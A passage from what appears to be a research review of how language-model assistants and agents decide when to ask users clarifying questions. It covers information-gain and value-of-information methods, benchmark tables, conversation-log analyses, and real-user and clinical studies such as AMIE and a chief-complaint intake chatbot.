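Attempting the task first works well only if the model can drop its first attempt when the user corrects it, and models in 2025 often failed to do this.

### Choosing the question that divides the programs

Structured query selection is convenient to apply to programming requests because a computer can check what each possible reading of the request would do. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) have the model write a sample of programs that fit the request so far, then five possible questions. The method works out the answer each program implies for each question. It asks the user the question whose answer has the highest entropy, with every program weighted equally, then turns the reply into a test that later programs must pass.

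One request in their data is to remove all elements that occur more than once from a list of numbers. This could mean deleting every copy of a repeated number or keeping one. Suppose the model has written four programs, two for each reading. If it asks what the output should be for the list 4, 4, 3, 5, 5, two programs return 3 and the other two return 4, 3, 5, so the answer provides one bit of information. Asking about the list 1, 2, 3 provides no information, because all four programs return it unchanged.

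Looking for even splits is safe here because each program gives one definite output. The answers also come from running the programs, so no language model has to predict them.

The test used 48 simple programming tasks from the HumanEval benchmark and 47 competition-level tasks from the APPS benchmark, all chosen because models didn't already solve them reliably. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed hidden tests after four questions, each asking for the correct output for a particular input.

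| Model | APPS, direct prompting | APPS, selected questions | HumanEval, direct prompting | HumanEval, selected questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2 | 50.7 | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.7 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.5 | 81.6 | 81.2 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.1 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 83.8 |

Kobalczyk and colleagues observe that selection helps more capable models less. That holds on HumanEval, where GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing, but not on APPS, where it gained more than any other model. GPT-4o-mini also gained 12 points on APPS when the user only had to confirm or reject a proposed output.

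Some of these gains may come from catching bugs rather than clearing up ambiguity. A question that divides the programs by their output on a new test can also rule out programs based on the correct interpretation of the request that contain a bug. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the extra examples could help even when the request was clear.

The replies also came from running a correct program. Someone who needs help with a competition-level problem may not know the correct output for an arbitrary input, and working it out by hand could be tedious.

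### Disagreement as a sign that something is missing

Active task disambiguation leaves open how to tell whether a request needs clarifying. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses disagreement between models as a sign that it does. Five models each answer the request, and the method groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. An entropy of 0.45 or more suggests that the assistant should ask. If one answer out of five differs in meaning from the rest, the entropy is already 0.72 bits, or 0.50 with natural logarithms, so any disagreement meets the threshold in either unit.

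Disagreement among the five models is an imperfect sign that a request is incomplete. The models can disagree because a question is hard, even though the user left nothing out, and they might all make the same assumption, for example that a football game means American football. So another model judges separately whether the request is incomplete, and a further model decides when the two signals conflict.

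If the assistant should ask, a model writes three questions about different missing details and invents a user's reply to each. The five models then answer again with each reply added, and the method selects the question that most reduces their disagreement. Unlike expected information gain (EIG), this score uses only one invented reply per question.

CLAIM, published in August 2026, is another case of amortization, since all of this work happens before deployment. The work produced about 10,000 examples for training a model with 8 billion parameters, which then decides in one step whether to ask and what to ask.

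To see what the last step contributed, Yang and colleagues trained a version on questions they had not ranked by information gain. The table gives results on three sets of requests before the final stage of reinforcement learning.

| Test set | Right detail asked about, with ranking | Right detail, without ranking | Right decision whether to ask, with ranking | Right decision, without ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
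| ClariLM-test | 55.2% | 43.1% | 79.6% | 77.7% |
| IN3 | 71.6% | 50.5% | 85.2% | 80.6% |
| CLAMBER | 62.3% | 45.0% | 62.0% | 60.4% |

Ranking clearly changed what the model asked about. However, a language model judged whether each question matched a single reference detail. Rao and Daumé's experts showed that a post often has several good questions, so a good question could fail to match.

Deciding whether to ask remained difficult. After all its training, CLAIM decided correctly for 65.2% of the CLAMBER requests. It reached 87.0% on IN3, but the published scores are consistent with a set of 108 requests, 95 of which need clarification. Always asking would be correct for 88% of those requests.

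### Agents that use tools

Some assistants can change an order or a booking themselves, so a wrong assumption can leave the user with something to undo. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, add a second, small model that follows such an agent's work and can put a question to the user after any step. They trained this "clarifier", a version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, with the reward

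R = [log P(goal | history, question, reply) − log P(goal | history)] / L

where the goal is a written description of what the user really wants and L is its length in tokens. A question earns a positive reward if the exchange makes the true goal more probable to the model. Staying silent earns zero, so the clarifier does better to keep quiet than to ask a distracting question. During training, the simulated user revealed details only in reply to specific questions, since a more forthcoming one would have rewarded vague questions too.

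The tests, which appeared in June 2026, covered 115 tasks for a simulated shop and 50 for an airline. The average success rate across five agents, including DeepSeek-V3.2, rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with the trained one, which asked 1.2 questions per task. An untrained Qwen3 8B asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the success rate to 23.0%. The trained clarifier's average gains were 1.4 percentage points on the shop tasks and 5.4 on the airline tasks, or about two extra successes out of 115 and three out of 50.

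Missing information was probably not the agents' main problem. With Qwen3 8B as the agent, success was 15.4% when requests were vague and only 18% when the agent knew the full goal from the start, so clarifying questions could not have helped it much.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) focuses on whether to ask. A single confidence score can be low because the task is hard or because the request is vague, and only a vague request is a reason to question the user. The paper's prompt therefore has the agent report, at every step, one score for its confidence in the next action and another for its doubt that the request is complete. The agent must ask for clarification when the doubt score reaches 0.5.

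In the test, half of the requests lacked a detail such as a product's color. For most models, the two separate numbers detected vague requests better than a single score did. But GPT-5.1 flagged only 10.5% of the vague shopping requests, and about three quarters of the requests it flagged were complete. GLM-4.7 flagged 83% of the vague requests, and 69% of the requests it flagged were vague. The extra self-assessment may also have interfered slightly with the agents' work, since average success across all the benchmarks was 27.0%, compared with 28.6% for the single score.

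When Matsnev's agents flagged a request as vague, they saw the whole original instruction, so they never had to write a good question. A real user would answer only what the assistant asked.

### Comparing a question with acting now

An informative answer may not change what the assistant should do, as with the blinking light on the router. The user also has to read the question and write a reply. A rule of asking until uncertainty is low enough doesn't account for either problem.

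In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, proposed a method called REVOIR that compares asking with acting at once:

V(ask) = expected result after the answer − cost of asking and answering

V(act) = expected result now + P(correction) × (expected result after correction − cost of correcting)

The assistant asks only if V(ask) is larger. If the user has no chance to correct it, V(act) is just the expected result now.

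To estimate these values for an ambiguous question, a language model lists five possible meanings with weights and writes five clarifying questions. It simulates the user's reply to each question under each meaning, then scores how well the assistant's resulting answer would serve the user. Each message has a length penalty, which is zero up to a word limit that the user sets and rises to 1 at twice that limit.

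Suppose a user wants a text translated into Portuguese, and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that they want Brazilian Portuguese and a 30% chance that they want European. A translation into the right variety is worth 1 to the user, and one into the wrong variety is worth 0. Asking tells the assistant which variety the user wants, but reduces the value of the result by 0.1.

| Situation | Translate into Brazilian Portuguese now | Ask first |
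|---|---|---|
| The user can't correct the choice | 0.70 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.90 |
| Correcting it costs 0.2 | 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Correcting it costs 0.6 | 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.82 | 0.90 |

Asking always inconveniences the user, while a correction does so only when the guess was wrong. If the inconvenience of asking is 0.1 and the guess has a 0.3 chance of being wrong, the assistant should ask when the inconvenience of a correction would exceed 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33. A correction might rate 0.2 while the user is looking at a draft, and 0.6 if the assistant has already sent the text to a client.

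The table assumes that the assistant always gets the translation right after a correction. Suppose instead that it sometimes kept its first version, as many of the models that Laban and Hayashi tested did, and got the translation right after only 70% of corrections. If a correction subtracted only 0.2, acting first would be worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.2), or 0.85, and asking would again be the better choice.

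REVOIR approximates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight of the most likely meaning. In this example, that gives the right figure, 0.3. But a single answer can sometimes cover every meaning, so that no user would need to make a correction. With five equally likely meanings, REVOIR would still assume an 80% chance of one.

### Fewer questions about ambiguous queries

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on factual questions with several possible meanings. GPT-4o-mini simulated a user who had one of these meanings in mind, and scored the final answer from 0 to 1. They compared REVOIR with REIGN, a variant that used the same beliefs and costs but aimed for information gain instead of a better answer. They also compared it with ReAct, a common form of prompting in which the model reasons before each step and decides for itself whether to ask.

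These results are for Llama 3.1 8B when the user couldn't correct the answer. The low limit allowed 100 free words per message for the assistant and 50 for the user, and the high limit allowed four times as many.

| Method | Questions | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 |
| REIGN, low limit | 1.96 | 0.526 |
| REVOIR, low limit | 1.94 | 0.537 |
| REIGN, high limit | 9.06 | 0.536 |
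| REVOIR, high limit | 5.57 | 0.553 |

With the high limit of ten questions, REIGN asked nine and still scored lower than REVOIR, which asked fewer than six. Only the objective differed, so this is direct evidence that reducing uncertainty can be the wrong aim. The differences in score are small, but even a model that was given the right answer and rephrased it scored only 0.619.

At the low limit, REVOIR scored about the same as ReAct while asking half as many questions. Its main advantage with this model was saving the user effort, but it used about four times as many tokens. With GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR's answers were also better than ReAct's, whether or not the user could correct them.

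When the user could correct wrong answers, REVOIR changed its behavior in line with the calculation. At the low limit, it asked an average of 1.00 questions instead of 1.94, but the user also made 1.25 corrections, so total interruptions rose slightly. At the high limit, total interruptions fell from 5.57 to 3.85. ReAct asked more questions when corrections were possible, 4.45 instead of 3.80, even though wrong guesses were then less serious.

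### Learning a household's preferences

The second experiment used a simulated kitchen in which an assistant prepares breakfast for someone with unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score is the percentage of these preferences that the finished meal satisfies. All the methods used Llama 3.1 70B. "Familiar people" are those whose preferences appeared in the training data or, for REVOIR, in the prompt's examples.

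| Method | Familiar people | New people | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Fine-tuned policy (Reflection-DPO) | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Knows every preference | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

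With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned policy, which satisfied 43% to 44%. The comparison is fairer for new people, because for familiar people REVOIR's prompt already contained the right profile among several others. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, while the fine-tuned policy could ask while cooking.

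The rule for deciding whether to ask or act can't account for most of this advantage. The version in the table keeps a separate probability for each possible preference, such as butter rather than oil. Another version used the same rule but weighed six complete profiles against each other. Without examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of the preferences, no more than ReAct did with about the same number of questions. Keeping separate probabilities raised the score by roughly 15 points.

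That may also be why two questions could do better than 22. The assistant that always asked had plenty of chances to learn the preferences, but it had to turn a long conversation into a plan. The experiment didn't include an assistant that aimed for EIG, so it doesn't show whether REVOIR's objective was better in the kitchen.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also varied how much GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before responding in the factual test. With ReAct, it asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above "low", and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. The researchers conclude that the models used the extra reasoning to work on their answers rather than consider whether a question would help. GPT-5 also asked few questions in Battleship.

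When the user couldn't correct the answer, GPT-5.4-mini asked too few questions. REVOIR got better answers from the same model, with reasoning turned off, by asking more.

Asking few questions is harder to call a mistake when corrections take little effort, because REVOIR's rule then leads to fewer questions. Under ReAct, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked almost no questions in that setting, which could be a sensible response, although it asked few in the other setting too. REVOIR still produced better answers than ReAct, but this doesn't prove that ReAct should have asked more, because REVOIR also considers five possible meanings when writing its answer, which could improve the answer by itself.

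Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best when it reasoned more and answered directly, beating every method that could ask questions. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. The scoring didn't penalize long answers, but for a simple fact many users would probably prefer a short list to a question. An assistant making breakfast can't offer several versions in the same way, because it has to cook one. The kitchen experiment didn't vary the amount of reasoning, so we don't know whether more reasoning would also have reduced the questions there.

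The case for acting first also depends on users noticing mistakes. Nine people read recorded conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them as the user. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 conversations. In ten of the others, they accepted an answer that the simulated user had rejected, and six of those answers conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. A real user might also have accepted those six answers, and the assistant would not have been corrected.

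## Evidence from real users

In most of the experiments so far, a language model or a program answered the questions, usually with access to the information being sought. Even Choudhury and colleagues tested film recommendations without real viewers. Unlike a simulated user, a person may skip a question, take time to reply or leave before the end. People also misread questions, get tired, don't know the answer or change their minds.

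Studies of real users show some of these problems, but they seldom compare ways of choosing a question. Only one of the studies below, on news preferences, had people answer questions selected by an explicit rule and compared the results with those from a prompted model's questions. The others test an assistant that asks questions or record ordinary chats.

### What conversation logs show

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined three collections of English conversations. WildChat and Bing Chat contain real users' exchanges with OpenAI models. In MultiWOZ, a person played the assistant.

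GPT-4o-mini labeled each message by its role in the conversation. A clarification tries to resolve an ambiguity or misunderstanding, while a follow-up builds on something the speaker has understood. Three of the authors also labeled a sample by hand. At first they often disagreed about whether a message was a clarification or a follow-up, but they reached a kappa of 0.71 after discussing and relabeling the cases. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched theirs reasonably well, with an average F1 score of 0.75. But clarifications are so rare that even small errors could distort their measured rate. If GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked 1% of other messages as clarifications, a true rate of 1% would look like about 2%.

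Models clarified in 2% of their turns and their users in 6%, which the abstract describes as models being three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification. However, the people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in 2% of their turns, so the logs don't show that models clarified less often than a person in the same role.

Users' messages differed more. Corrections made up 18% of users' messages to models but 3% of their messages to human assistants, while rephrasings made up 5% and 4%, respectively. The tasks in the three collections also differed, which may explain part of this gap.

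Some WildChat users gave up on a conversation and started a new one. Among users with several conversations, 10.7% of conversations repeated or corrected a request from the previous half hour. A user's message had a 12% chance of rephrasing or correcting something at the start, and a 30% chance if their previous message had done so. A simulated user that keeps supplying details until the task is finished can't reproduce this behavior.

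Shaikh and colleagues then built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to predict from the request alone what the user would do next. If it predicted that the user would need to correct or clarify something, the right response was a clarifying question. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, averaged 23.2%, below the 33% expected from random choice. The models responded correctly in 96% of the cases that needed no question and in about 2% of the rest.

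These low scores depend on a debatable standard. The predictor scored 0.61, only somewhat better than chance (0.5), although Shaikh and colleagues kept only the requests for which its prediction was correct and confident. A user who clarifies something later might still have wanted an answer first. For example, one request in the test is "What causes tailbone pain?", and many people would rather read a list of causes than answer a clarifying question.

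### How people react to questions

In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), 50 people in the United States judged 230 items, each with a user's message and three possible responses. One response answered directly, another asked about the task or tried to keep the user engaged, and the third asked a question meant to arouse curiosity. Participants most often preferred the direct answer and found it more natural. They were most open to questions when the message asked for advice or help with creative work or research.

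These participants judged only a single reply, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this kind of rating trains models to guess. People who worked through a whole task with CollabLLM were more satisfied than those who used the comparison assistants.

In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), people who completed a short survey rated the automated interviewer more highly than people who completed a long one, although both surveys used the same technology. The interviewer sometimes misheard uncommon words. In the first round of calls, it and the respondent also sometimes each waited for the other to speak.

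The largest experiment on follow-up questions had 1,800 participants. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) ran it in July 2024 and reported it in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, which *Survey Research Methods* published in August 2026. The chatbots were versions of GPT-3, which was already old when the survey ran. Participants answered questions about the most important national issue, the economy, where they got their news and, if they were employed, their job. One group answered a standard survey. In the second group, the chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked whether the category was right. In the third, it asked people to say more or to make their answer more relevant.

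The follow-up questions led to more detailed and informative answers but made the experience slightly worse for respondents, even though the chatbot could ask at most one follow-up per survey question. Barari and colleagues set that limit because earlier research had linked too many follow-ups to more missing answers. The experiment doesn't compare ways of choosing which questions to ask.

It also found an error that simulated answerers may not make. Some respondents agreed with a category that was wrong, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Suppose the chatbot's category is right half the time, and people shown a wrong category still say yes one time in five. One answer in ten is then wrong, the same rate that Grand and colleagues assumed in Battleship, but every wrong answer is a yes. After a yes, the category has a 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%, chance of being right, whereas the Battleship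 formula would give 90%. After a no, the category is certainly wrong, but the formula would still give it a 10% chance of being right. A method that treats both answers as equally reliable would give too much weight to a yes and too little to a no.

REVOIR can subtract a penalty for every message, but someone has to choose the size of that penalty. These studies suggest that the right size depends on the kind of request and on how many questions the person has already answered.

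### Asking people about their preferences

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could learn what people wanted by questioning them, an approach they called generative active task elicitation (GATE). The 388 participants each spent five minutes on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a program should accept. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked yes/no questions, asked open-ended questions, or made up examples for participants to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead, and for the articles, two more groups labeled existing examples.

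Each person then judged new cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each one. The main measure was how much the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer had risen from its level before the conversation. The measure added up these gains over the five minutes, so early progress counted for more.

GPT-4's questions did better than the written paragraphs in seven of ten comparisons on this measure, and in six of ten on the final probability alone. The advantage over other methods was statistically significant only in some of the comparisons about articles and email addresses. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so. GATE used direct prompting throughout, so its results support asking questions but can't show whether a scoring rule would have chosen better ones.

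The email task also showed that people can be wrong about their own preferences. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A simulated user with a fixed profile is less likely to make this kind of mistake.

Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 could replace the participants by playing people with invented biographies. It simulated people well for articles and email addresses but not for the moral questions, so simulated participants may be adequate for some subjects but misleading for others.

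#### Selected questions compared with prompted ones

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, added explicit selection in a system called OPEN. GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science. A hypothesis is a set of weights, one for each feature, and an article's score is the sum of the weights of the features it has. The probability that the reader prefers article a to article b is

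P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(a) − score(b)))

If a scores one point more than b, the reader should choose a 73% of the time. An unexpected choice therefore makes a hypothesis less likely but doesn't eliminate it, which suits people who aren't perfectly consistent.

Each question offers two options, and each option combines two of the ten features that GPT-4 supplies. This gives 45 possible options and 990 possible pairs of options. OPEN calculates which pair has the highest expected information gain (EIG), and GPT-4 turns that pair into an ordinary question with two invented articles as examples.

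The experiment had 255 participants, divided among six combinations of questions and predictions. After five minutes of questions, each person chose one article from each of 15 pairs of New York Times articles. The measure was the gain in prediction accuracy, again accumulated over the conversation.

The direct test of selection compared 44 people who answered OPEN's questions with 48 who answered either/or questions that GPT-4 wrote when prompted. The same Bayesian model made predictions for both groups and did better with OPEN's questions. This is limited evidence that explicit selection can improve on direct prompting, because the groups were small and the task covered only news articles. The comparison may also have favored OPEN, since the Bayesian model could use only what its ten features expressed, and OPEN built its questions from those features.

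The form of the question also mattered. When GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions did far better than both kinds of either/or questions, including those OPEN selected. A person answering freely can mention something that isn't on any list of features. But OPEN's questions combined with the Bayesian predictions did best, and given the same questions, the Bayesian model predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. As in Battleship, a separate calculation helped both to choose the questions and to use the answers.

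Users noticed some of the failures. One person said the chatbot that asked open-ended questions "did not seem to pick up on many parts of my input", and another complained that it kept repeating the same question. A different group saw OPEN's comparisons as raw lists of features. Their answers led to worse predictions, and one person described being "thoroughly confused". A question with high expected information gain (EIG) can yield much less information if the person doesn't understand it.

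Both experiments used GPT-4, so their evidence of how well models ask questions is now mainly of historical interest. Newer work has developed the methods further. *VISTA* (2026) chooses survey questions by how much they should reveal about the answers it has to predict, much like Wang and colleagues' method. It stops when the best remaining question should reveal less than a set fraction of what the best one should have revealed at the start, so some people get fewer questions than others. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) compares its method with a prompted model. The prompt instructs the model to ask questions that are easy to answer, such as a choice from 1 to 5, and not to record a preference when the user has no strong one.

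Asking can also raise expectations. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), an assistant asks about two of the three choices involved in a recommendation. The experiment is designed to compare advice that violates a preference on one of those two choices with advice that violates a preference on the third. Researchers rated and selected the questions beforehand, so the study tests the effects of asking questions, not a model's ability to choose them.

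### Symptoms that never reached the model

People seeking medical advice may not know which details matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this with 1,298 people in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, then said what kind of care the patient needed and which conditions might be responsible. Three groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

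The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

The control group did better than all three chatbot groups at naming a relevant condition. About 43% of answers about what kind of care to seek were right, with no significant difference between the groups.

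Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16, sometimes because the model asked. The participants had the whole scenario in front of them but apparently didn't realize which facts the model needed. Some mainly asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", and one seems to have withheld information on purpose to test the model's suggestions.

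This problem, which better clarifying questions could have reduced, explains only part of the failure. On average, the share of cases in which the model named a relevant condition was about 26 percentage points lower when it talked to a person than when it worked alone, partly because models misread what people wrote. The share fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the person's final answer. The models typically suggested about two conditions, only a third of them correct, and people weren't good at picking the right one. A fuller history might have produced a shorter and more accurate list, but the trial can't show this, because it tested ordinary chatbots and didn't vary how they asked questions.

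The researchers repeated the experiment with language models in place of the participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did, and chose the right kind of care in 57.3%. Their results were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right kind of care or all ten chose the wrong kind.

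The simulations were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. Their scores only weakly predicted people's choices of care and had no relationship with how often people named a relevant condition. This is a serious problem for the simulated diagnosis experiments earlier in this report. A method that beats another with simulated patients may also beat it with real ones, but these results give little reason to expect an advantage of the same size.

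All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask for missing symptoms more often. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would narrow the gap or only do better when working alone.

### Taking histories in clinics

Google's AMIE is built to question the patient rather than wait for a complete description. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent appointment, while a doctor watched on a shared screen. AMIE used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow.

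AMIE keeps a list of possible diagnoses and missing information and uses it to write its questions. Before giving an assessment, it summarizes the information it has gathered and invites corrections. This gives the model more structure than a plain prompt, but AMIE doesn't use a formula to score alternative questions, so the study doesn't test structured query selection.

Of the 114 patients who started the chat, 100 finished it, and 98 of those also attended their appointment. Twelve of the other 14 didn't finish because of technical problems or departures from the study's procedure. The remaining two turned out to be ineligible because they wanted to discuss something other than the recorded reason for their visit. Supervisors said that older patients often needed more time, partly because they typed slowly and had longer medical histories. The study excluded people who could chat only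 on a phone and paid each patient $25 or $50, so completion might be lower in ordinary use.

AMIE listed up to seven possible diagnoses for each of 98 patients. The list included the eventual diagnosis for 88 patients and ranked it first for 55. The study had no comparison group, so these figures don't show how much the questions contributed. AMIE often had a good list early in the conversation, and some patients' opening complaints may have been enough to produce one. Its uncertainty also fell by a similar amount whether its final list was right or wrong, so a model's growing confidence is weak evidence that it asked good questions.

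Independent doctors who didn't know which diagnoses were AMIE's rated them about as highly as those of the clinic's own staff. But the staff could examine the patient and had access to AMIE's transcript before the visit, so the two sets of diagnoses weren't independent. Excluding surveys in which staff said they couldn't review the transcript, they found it helpful in 33 of 44. The Lancet has since published the study, which Schaekermann (2026) announced for Google in October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Patients and doctors described better conversations in interviews, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that AMIE caused an improvement.

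A randomized trial in China offers stronger evidence that asking patients questions before a visit can help. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* reports results for 2,069 participants, some of whom answered questions from a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA without help from staff, compared with 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it. Patients who used PreA also rated ease of communication with the doctor higher, at 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44.

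The specialists in the comparison group received reports containing only the patient's age and sex, while PreA's reports also suggested diagnoses and tests. The trial therefore tested a complete intake system, and can't show whether PreA asked the best questions. PreA saved time for doctors but not for patients, who spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot to shorten the consultation by 1.3 minutes.
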